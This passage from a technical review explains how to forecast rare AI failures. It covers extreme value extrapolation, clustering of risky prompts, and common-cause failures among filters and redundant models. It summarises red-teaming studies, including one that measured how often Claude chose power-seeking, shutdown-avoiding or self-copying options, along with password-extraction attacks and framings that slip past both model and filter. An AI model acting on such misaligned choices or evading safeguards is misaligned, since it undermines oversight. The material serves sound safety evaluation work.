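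When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate on average for the one-layer and four-layer models than the recombination method described earlier. The two methods were about equally accurate for the two-layer model, and splitting's advantage became less consistent once the researchers removed targets with unreliable reference probabilities. Recombination did better when underestimates counted more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, so a tester worried about missed dangers might reasonably prefer it. It was also at least 300 times faster.

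## Extreme value methods: extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Extreme value methods use ordinary test prompts, whereas importance sampling and splitting steer the sampling towards failures. The tester measures the per-query risk of each prompt, sees how quickly the highest risks grow as the test gets larger, and extends that trend to the size of the deployment. Hydrologists similarly use 50 years of river levels to estimate the size of a flood expected once in 500 years.

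### Two limit laws

The first law describes the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Shift and rescale this maximum to keep it in a fixed range as n grows. If its distribution then settles down at all, it takes the form

P(max ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The number ξ describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off like a power law, and a new record can be many times the old one. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper bound. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the *Gumbel distribution*, which is the limit for normal, lognormal and exponential distributions, among others.

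The second law describes how far values exceed a high threshold u:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. This law uses every value above the threshold, not just the largest. When ξ is zero, the right side becomes e^(−y/σ). The logarithm of the share of values above a level then falls in a straight line as the level rises, and a tester can extend that line beyond the data.

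Both laws require independent, or nearly independent, draws from a single distribution. They also hold only in the limit, and neither specifies how large a sample must be for the approximation to be good. A tail can look straight over the whole range observed in a test and still bend just beyond that range.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues assume a straight line for a transformed version of per-query risk. Their method has four steps:

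1. Measure the per-query risk p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1, so the forecast risk can never exceed 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i in m queries score at least as high as the one ranked i. Fit a straight line, log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a risk.

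On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has a risk of one in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a risk of one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of a third. Further reductions of a third give the forecasts:

| Query | −log p | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
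| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If the line holds throughout the tail, the failure rate averaged over all traffic is about 1.3 in a million. About 90% of that comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 queries would contain hardly any of them.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measured risks. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a risk of 5 in 100,000 instead of 10, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%. A rising line also eventually approaches 100%, but no query in the example population has a risk above 20%, so any rising line must overestimate the worst query's risk once the deployment is large enough.

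Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Picking the riskiest query from a larger sample resembles adding optimisation steps. The analogy doesn't prove that the tail is straight, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### Forecasts of harmful instructions

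The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries from one set of instructions. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast outcomes in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

They forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest per-query risk among the n deployment queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. This baseline treats −log p as lognormal and extrapolates from typical queries rather than the riskiest ones.

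| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Gumbel-tail forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

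Larger tests reduced the average error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 20 with 1,000. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the log-normal method was slightly better. Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many test sets halved their error, measured in orders of magnitude, which suggests that much of the error comes from which ten top queries each test set happens to contain.

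The aggregate-risk experiments used deployments of up to 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. Deployments larger than 100,000 added no new queries, so the experiments don't test extrapolation to rarer ones.

Most of these results are for the probability that the model outputs one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which the tester can calculate from the model's token probabilities. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated each query's risk by sampling 100 to 500 answers and checking whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest risk among up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three for reusing the highest risk in the test. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% among the forecast queries, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

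When the tester estimates risks by sampling, the highest estimates are partly due to chance. If 10,000 queries all had a risk of 0.1% and the tester sampled 100 answers to each, about 46 queries would produce two or more failures and so appear to have a risk of at least 2%. The tester can avoid this bias by re-estimating the top queries' risks from fresh answers before fitting the line. Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed.

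#### Misaligned actions

The same researchers asked how often a change of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The extreme value method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

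When Jones and colleagues averaged or otherwise combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well. They also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

#### Choosing a red-teaming model

A forecast can help compare options even if the risks it predicts are too high or too low. In another experiment, a red-teamer had to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. The method picked the option with the higher worst-query risk 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

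#### How far the evidence reaches

The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic is 2.5 million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also note that they provide no uncertainty estimates and don't study changes in the kinds of queries users send, including when attackers adapt to the model.

A further limit, more important for correlated failures, is that each misuse forecast effectively stayed within a single prompt family, because all the queries about a substance had the same topic and came from the same instructions. The results are evidence that risks within a family can follow a predictable curve, but they provide little evidence about traffic that mixes thousands of families, where the next dangerous query may have nothing in common with the previous ones.

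### Where forecast errors come from

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error into three parts. The first is noise in the ranks. The method treats the highest of m scores as roughly a 1-in-m event, but the typical highest score is somewhat rarer than that. This makes the forecast too high on average, which probably helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates. Assigning different probabilities to the ranked scores can remove the average bias, but not the noise.

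Curvature causes the second part. The forecast is too high if the scores grow more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too low if they grow faster. The third part appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

Underestimates appear to be a practical problem with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They divided the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, so the two had the same distribution. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude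 too low.

They fix this by fine-tuning the model until its tail fits the line. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Prompts with optimised endings made up 0.32% of the attempts to extract it, so a test of 44 attempts would usually include none of them, while a deployment of 891 attempts would nearly always include at least one. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. A version of the training that changed the model very little reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

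These improvements held for passwords and sets of prompts not used in training, but Schwarzer and Niekum didn't test new kinds of attack, and the training data already included the optimised prompts. The results therefore show that the method can make a known rare danger more predictable, but not that it would help with a kind of attack that nobody has found.

### Forecasting risk for reworded requests

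Angell and colleagues avoid choosing a tail shape. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries with a per-query risk of at most τ. For n new independent queries, the probability that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They applied this to their 7,725 reworded requests, 25 versions of each of 309 originals. They used a random 30% to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts matched the outcomes well at several values of τ.

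The random split makes this an easy test. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request land in the 70% is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. Almost every request therefore appeared on both sides of the split, and the result mainly shows that some rewordings can predict the risk of others. Putting all the rewordings of a request on the same side would have tested whether the method works for new requests.

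Without a fitted tail, the forecast also cannot go beyond the highest risk in the test. Above that level F(τ) is 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of queries. The forecast is suitable for predicting risks the test has already covered, but not for predicting the risk of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

### Extrapolating from mild errors to severe ones

A tester can also extrapolate from the severity of errors instead of their probability. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, borrowed a law from seismology in which the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m satisfies

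log₁₀ N = a − bm.

A small b means that severe events are relatively common. Wang gave 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open models and scored their errors on a scale up to 4, the level for confident fabrications. With scores based on human judgments, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. With automated scores, only 31 pairs did.

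In the clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. If both lines held, an increase of two points in severity would leave 4.9% of DeepSeek's errors and 0.6% of Ministral's. This comparison is uncertain because, in the automated scoring, the fit for DeepSeek used all its errors, while the fit for Ministral used only those scored 2.5 or higher. The choice of cut-off can reverse the apparent relation between a model's size and its slope.

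Wang then used errors on the easiest questions to predict the number of severe errors on the hardest. The prediction was much too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, averaging 0.92 and 0.96, but the harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Even with the right slope, a tester would therefore underestimate severe failures if real queries were harder than those in the test. A straight line was also the best fit for only four of the models.

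### When the riskiest prompts share a family

The limit laws can be adapted to dependent values. If the values in a sequence share the distribution F and distant values are nearly independent, the maximum often satisfies

P(max of n values ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

for high u. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the *extremal index*. The largest of n dependent values then behaves like the largest of nθ independent ones. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, illustrate this with a sequence in which each value is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers. A very high number appears three times in a row, so θ is 1/3.

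A tester can't calculate θ from the intra-cluster correlation alone, because ordinary correlation doesn't determine θ. In a series where each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise, θ for the size of the values depends on the noise distribution. If the noise is normal, θ is 1, so the most extreme values still occur singly. If the noise has heavy tails (a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom), θ is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59.

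For a test built from independent families, 1/θ is the average number of prompts above u in a family that has at least one. Janßen and Segers (2022), in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*, warn against confusing this average with a larger one, the average size of the cluster around a randomly chosen extreme value. The same two averages, 2.9 and 5.9 failures, accounted for the difference between the beta-binomial and effective-size bounds for clustered tests.

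#### Ten points from one family

Suppose the risks follow the line in the worked example, but all the prompts in a family have nearly the same risk. The standard test has 200 families of 50 prompts, so θ is about 1/50. On that line, the riskiest of 200 families typically has a risk of about 5 in a million. The ten highest scores then all come from that family, with risks of, say, 4 to 6 in a million.

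The method treats the riskiest query as the top 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-riskiest as the top 1 in 1,000, so risk appears to hardly change with a tenfold increase in rarity. A line through those two points forecasts a risk of 9 in a million for the top 1-in-100,000 query. The true figure is 1.7%, about 1,900 times higher. The forecast is too low because the line is fitted to small differences between similar prompts and misses the growth in risk from one family of prompts to another.

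*Declustering* reduces each group of related extremes to one value. For data in time order, *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) puts two extreme values in the same cluster unless a long enough run of ordinary values separates them. It then estimates how often extremes occur by counting clusters instead of individual extremes. The order of prompts is arbitrary, so the tester should cluster them by family label instead.

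Climate researchers often keep the maximum of each cluster. For estimating the failure rate per query, keeping one random prompt from each family is better, because the riskiest of 50 prompts isn't typical of its family. In the example, this leaves 200 independent draws. Their ten highest scores cover roughly the top 1-in-20 to the top 1-in-200 query. If we ignore random variation, a line through these scores gives the correct forecast of 1.7%, even though the tester discarded 98% of the prompts.

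The drawback is a longer extrapolation from less extreme data. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (Drees, 2007) recommends declustering mainly for short, clearly separate clusters, such as wave heights in storms, and notes that it wastes information when clusters are large. The alternative is to use all the extreme values and widen the error bars to allow for dependence. For the standard test, the tester would then need several hundred top scores instead of ten, so that the fit covers enough families.

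#### Clustering in the deployment

Queries can also cluster in deployment, for example if thousands of people try the same trick. If θ were 1/50 there too, the worst of 100,000 queries would resemble the worst of 2,000 independent ones, and its typical risk would be 0.03% instead of 1.7%. But clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, so multiplying the failure rate by θ would be a mistake.

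### When the dangerous family is missing

Declustering can't help if the test contains no prompts from the dangerous family. In the example population, this happens in 98% of standard tests. All 10,000 prompts then have a risk of one in 100 million. Even if the tester could measure each risk exactly, the ten highest scores would be identical, and the natural forecast would be one in 100 million at any scale. That forecast would be 2,000 times too low for the failure rate and 20 million times too low for the risk of the worst query.

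If risks varied among the harmless families, the points would form a sloping line, perhaps a very straight one, but the line would still describe only ordinary traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum show more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries once the deployment is large enough.

When the standard test includes the hazardous family, the ten highest scores all correspond to a 20% risk. The forecast for the worst query is then correct, but the family appears to make up 1 in 200 queries, fifty times its true share.

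Drawing 10,000 prompts independently raises the chance of including the family to 63%. When it is included, the ten highest prompts usually contain one or two hazardous ones. With one prompt at 20% and nine at one in 100 million, the fitted line gives a forecast of 94% for the top 1-in-100,000 query, because it treats two separate groups as one tail. The tester should report the 20% prompt, because it is stronger evidence than any line fitted through it.

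Measuring per-query risk does make the family easier to detect. With 20 outputs per prompt, the independent test finds at least one failure 63% of the time, up from 18% with one output per prompt. But generating the same 200,000 outputs from 200,000 different prompts would raise the chance to 98%. Repeated sampling is better only if independent prompts are scarce.

### Checking the line

Different checks detect different faults:

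| Check | Top scores share a family | Tail bends | Dangerous family missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the families among the ten highest scores | Yes | No | No |
| Refit with one random prompt per family | Yes | No | No |
| Refit with more or fewer top scores | Sometimes | Yes, within the test's range | No |
| Fit on some families and forecast the others | Yes | Yes, within the test's range | No |
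| Score failures found by other means | No | Sometimes | Yes, if they come from that family |

Statisticians have versions of these checks for time series. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes plots that show whether the estimated θ stays stable as the threshold rises. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) notes that researchers can check whether θ is compatible with 1 after declustering, which would mean the remaining extremes no longer cluster. A test that misses a family can still pass both checks, because the estimate of θ uses only the families in the sample.

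The most informative check on the line itself is to forecast the highest risk in held-out families. A tester with 200 families could fit the line to 20, forecast the highest risk in the other 180, and repeat this with different random splits. If the forecasts are usually too low for nine times as many families, there is little reason to trust them for a million times as many. Good forecasts would support the line only over the range tested.

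As in importance sampling, a real failure found by other means can reveal a missing family. For example, a prompt with a 20% risk of failure would stand out if the forecast risk for even the rarest queries was one in 100 million.

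## Common-cause models: when safeguards or several models fail together

Developers usually put safeguards around a model, such as a filter that screens its outputs, a second model that reviews them, or a person who approves risky actions. A failure then does harm only if every safeguard misses it. Multiplying the model's failure rate by each safeguard's miss rate gives the rate of these missed failures only if the safeguards miss failures independently of one another and of whatever made the model fail.

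### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose the developer in the example population adds an output filter that misses 1% of harmful outputs, averaged over a large and varied test set. The model fails 20 times in a day of a million queries. Multiplying 20 by 1% gives a predicted 0.2 failures a day that get past the filter.

But the filter misses half the harmful outputs from the hazardous family, perhaps because the framing that gets a request past the model's refusals also makes the answer look harmless. Nearly all the model's failures come from this family, so 10 a day get through, fifty times as many as predicted. The 1% miss rate is accurate for the test set, where the family can make up no more than 2% of the examples (missing half of a larger share would push the average above 1%), but in real traffic the family makes up 99.95% of failures.

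Let g(x) be the probability that the filter misses a failure on query x. The rate of failures that reach users is

E[r(X)g(X)] = E[r(X)] × E[g(X)] + Cov[r(X), g(X)].

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance, which is positive when the filter tends to fail on the same queries as the model. In the example, the covariance accounts for nearly all of the rate at which failures get through, which is 1 in 100,000 queries.

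### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem. A reactor may have several identical pumps so that it can lose one safely, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable all of them. Engineers have regarded such *common-cause failures* as a dominant source of unreliability in redundant systems since the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment from the 1970s (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, 2013).

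The simplest model uses a single number, the *beta factor*, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each component fails with probability Q, a shared cause disables all of them with probability beta factor × Q. The rest of each component's failures are independent. For two components,

P(both fail) ≈ beta factor × Q + [(1 − beta factor) × Q]².

If two channels each fail 1 time in 1,000 and the beta factor is 5%, the probability that a shared cause makes both fail is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The probability that both fail independently is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The channels therefore fail together about 5 times in 100,000, compared with 1 in a million if all their failures were independent.

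| Design | All fail, if independent | All fail, beta factor 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 51 in a million |
| Two channels, each failing 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Three channels, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 in a million | 50 in a million |

Making both channels ten times more reliable reduces joint failures tenfold rather than a hundredfold. A third channel hardly helps, because in the model the shared cause disables it too.

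For two similar channels that rarely fail, the beta factor nearly equals the correlation between their failures, which is 0.04995 in the first row. The beta factor corresponds to the intra-cluster correlation ρ, but for channels instead of prompts.

A model and its filter have very different failure rates, so it isn't obvious which rate the beta factor should multiply. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models from an international standard for safety-related electronics. They multiply the failure rate of the most reliable component. In the example population, that is the model, with 20 failures a day. With a beta factor of 5%, one of these would get through, and the filter would miss 1% of the other 19, for a total of about 1.2 a day. The true figure is 10, which would require a beta factor of about 50%. A developer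 who borrowed the 5% from industrial equipment would get closer than one who assumed independence, but would still underestimate the harm eightfold.

### When a shared cause disables only some components

A flood may disable two pumps out of four. The *alpha-factor model* allows for this by using the share of failure events, α_j, that involve exactly j of the k components. If Q is one component's total failure rate, the rate at which a particular set of j components fails together, and no others do, is

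q_j = [jα_j/(α₁ + 2α₂ + … + kα_k)] × Q/C(k − 1, j − 1).

The part in square brackets converts shares of events into shares of component failures, because an event of size j contains j component failures. C(k − 1, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other j − 1 components. This form is useful because engineers usually have plenty of data on Q, the failure rate of single components, and very little on joint failures.

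With two components, the part in brackets for j = 2 is the beta factor. Troffaes and colleagues give the invented but realistic example of two power lines that supply the same customers. In 12 years there were 11 failure events, three of which took out both lines, so α₂ is 3/11, or 27%. Those 11 events included 14 line failures, six of them in double events, so the beta factor is 6/14, or 43%. An analyst who used 27% as the beta factor would underestimate how often the customers lose power.

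#### Estimating the shares from a few dozen events

Joint failures are rare, so the counts for the worst events are often zero. In another of their examples, a system with four redundant components has had 36 failure events, of which 35 involved a single component and one involved two. Three or four components have never failed together. The raw estimate of α₄ is therefore zero, which is no more believable than a failure rate of zero after a test with no failures.

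The usual remedy is a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta prior to more than two outcomes. If the analyst expects a share t_j before seeing the data and gives this expectation the weight of s events, the estimate after N events, n_j of them of size j, is

(n_j + s × t_j)/(N + s).

When n_j is zero, the prior determines almost everything:

| Prior expectation for α₄ | Weight s | Estimate after 36 events |
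|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 25% (all four sizes equally likely) | 4 | 2.5% |

The highest estimate is almost a hundred times the lowest. Troffaes and colleagues therefore use a whole set of priors and report the lowest and highest answers, an approach called *robust Bayesian analysis*. To choose the range for s, the analyst imagines data and judges how many single failures in a row would halve the highest probability they give to multiple failures, and how many multiple failures in a row would halve the lowest probability they give to single ones. Troffaes and colleagues suggest ten for the first number and one for the second in this example. With those numbers, if the prior expectation for α₄ can be anything from 0 to 0.5%, the estimate lies between 0 and 0.11%.

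For the power lines, they combine the 12 years of local records with national statistics showing that 10% to 20% of failures are double. Multiplying their bounds gives 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year, slightly below the 0.25 in the local records.

The range for α₄ holds only for the priors in the set, which all expect a share of at most 0.5%, and it excludes the 2.5% in the last row of the table. Power companies and nuclear plants can base such limits on decades of records, but AI developers have nothing comparable for severe failures. If the prior expectation could be anything from 0 to 100%, the upper estimate of α₄ would be 5% with a weight of 2 and 22% with a weight of 10. The zero-failure bound from 36 independent events is 8%, so a few dozen events without a total failure don't justify much confidence in a low α₄ by themselves.

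### Common shocks

Marshall and Olkin's *common-shock model* represents the causes of failure directly, as shocks that arrive at random. Each possible set of components has its own kind of shock, which arrives at its own rate and disables exactly that set. If shocks that disable only the first of two components arrive at rate λ₁, and shocks that disable both arrive at rate λ₁₂, the first component's beta factor is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₁₂).

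If each set of components that could fail together has its own rate, ten components require 1,023 rates, far too many to estimate. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, mention two simplifications from nuclear safety analysis. In the *binomial failure rate* model, a shock reaches every component, and each fails independently with the same probability. A *lethal shock* disables all the components.

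In the example population, the hazardous family acts like a shock that arrives on 1 query in 10,000. The model then fails with probability 0.2, and the filter misses the failure with probability 0.5. Suppose the developer adds more filters, each of which also misses half the family's harmful outputs. The number of failures that get through depends on whether the filters miss the same half:

| Filters | Failures a day, if each misses a random half | Failures a day, if all miss the same half |
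|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 10 |

Testing each filter alone would give a 50% miss rate in both columns. To tell which column applies, the developer has to run at least two filters on the same harmful outputs and count the outputs that both miss.

### Programs written separately

Software fails because of design faults rather than physical causes such as floods or wear, and identical copies of a program contain the same faults. Engineers in aerospace and rail therefore tried *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system compares or votes on their outputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) lists the Airbus A320 family and several railway signalling systems as examples. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted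 the communication that helps engineers catch errors in the requirements.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

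Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The universities' different teaching didn't prevent this, since all the common faults identified in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

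The results may not apply to professional programmers, since students wrote the programs, but Knight and Leveson note that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They studied one small problem and conclude only that multi-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently.

Showing that programs do fail independently is much harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Suppose two programs each fail 1 time in 1,000, and a tester wants to confirm that they fail together at most once in a million. This takes about 3 million tests of the pair without a joint failure. Testing the combined system directly takes the same number, so assuming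 independence reduces testing only if the tester doesn't check the assumption.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers don't need to communicate, or even to make the same mistake, for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this happens. Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams working independently both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

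E[d(X)²] = (E[d(X)])² + Var[d(X)].

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. For two programs that each fail 1 time in 1,000 on average, the result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Where the failures occur | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| On all inputs equally | 1 in a million |
| On 1% of inputs, where 10% of programs fail | 100 in a million |
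| On 0.1% of inputs, where every program fails | 1,000 in a million |

Difficulty also determines when voting helps. On an input of difficulty d, a majority of three programs is wrong with probability 3d² − 2d³, which is less than d when d is below one half and greater than d when d is above one half. Voting therefore makes results worse on inputs that most programs get wrong.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. With difficulties d₁(x) and d₂(x), the joint failure probability is

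E[d₁(X)d₂(X)] = E[d₁(X)] × E[d₂(X)] + Cov[d₁(X), d₂(X)].

This is the same equation as for the model and its filter. The covariance can be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Because d₁d₂ is never more than the average of d₁² and d₂², the rate at which a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the rates for a pair using only the first method and a pair using only the second.

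Both models describe pairs of programs drawn at random. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that a user has one specific pair, which may be much better or worse than average. An ordinary program either fails on an input or doesn't, so how often a specific pair fails together depends on how much their sets of failing inputs overlap. The formula also applies to a specific pair of language models that sample their answers separately, with their per-query risks as d₁ and d₂. For example, if the model in the example population answers each query twice, both answers fail on 0.0001 × 0.2² = 4 queries in a million, or four a day. Squaring the failure rate would give one such query every seven years.

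Running the same program again on a slightly changed input can sometimes replace running a second program. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight did this with inputs on which the interceptor programs had failed. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A developer could reword a query and compare the model's answers, but this would help only if the model's failures depend on the exact wording.

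### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the interceptor task to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common error was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

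Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 different-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But most of that improvement is due to one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. If failures had been independent, votes of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

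*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when solutions fail together, using 224 programming problems and solutions from twelve models. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from one model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, than on ordinary inputs. If harmful behaviour follows the same pattern, safeguards would be least independent on unusual queries, where developers most need them.

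### Wrong answers that language models share

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

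Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public source connects the two. Using one to check the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks their shared errors as correct.

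Agreement on wrong answers measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it does not measure how often they fail together. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose among wrong options at random.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models fail together while allowing for tempting options. They collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, because text with shared patterns compresses better. To remove the effect of using the same characters, they compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the text.

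Pairs whose text differed more by this measure shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged −0.216 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but a correlation of this size explains only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs and about half that, 0.086, in the most diverse group. Choosing models by this measure could therefore reduce joint errors, but even the most diverse pairs were far from independent.

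### When every model is wrong

The critical number for a group of models or safeguards is the *all-wrong rate*, the share of queries on which every member fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Neither voting among the models nor selecting one model's answer can produce a correct answer to those problems.

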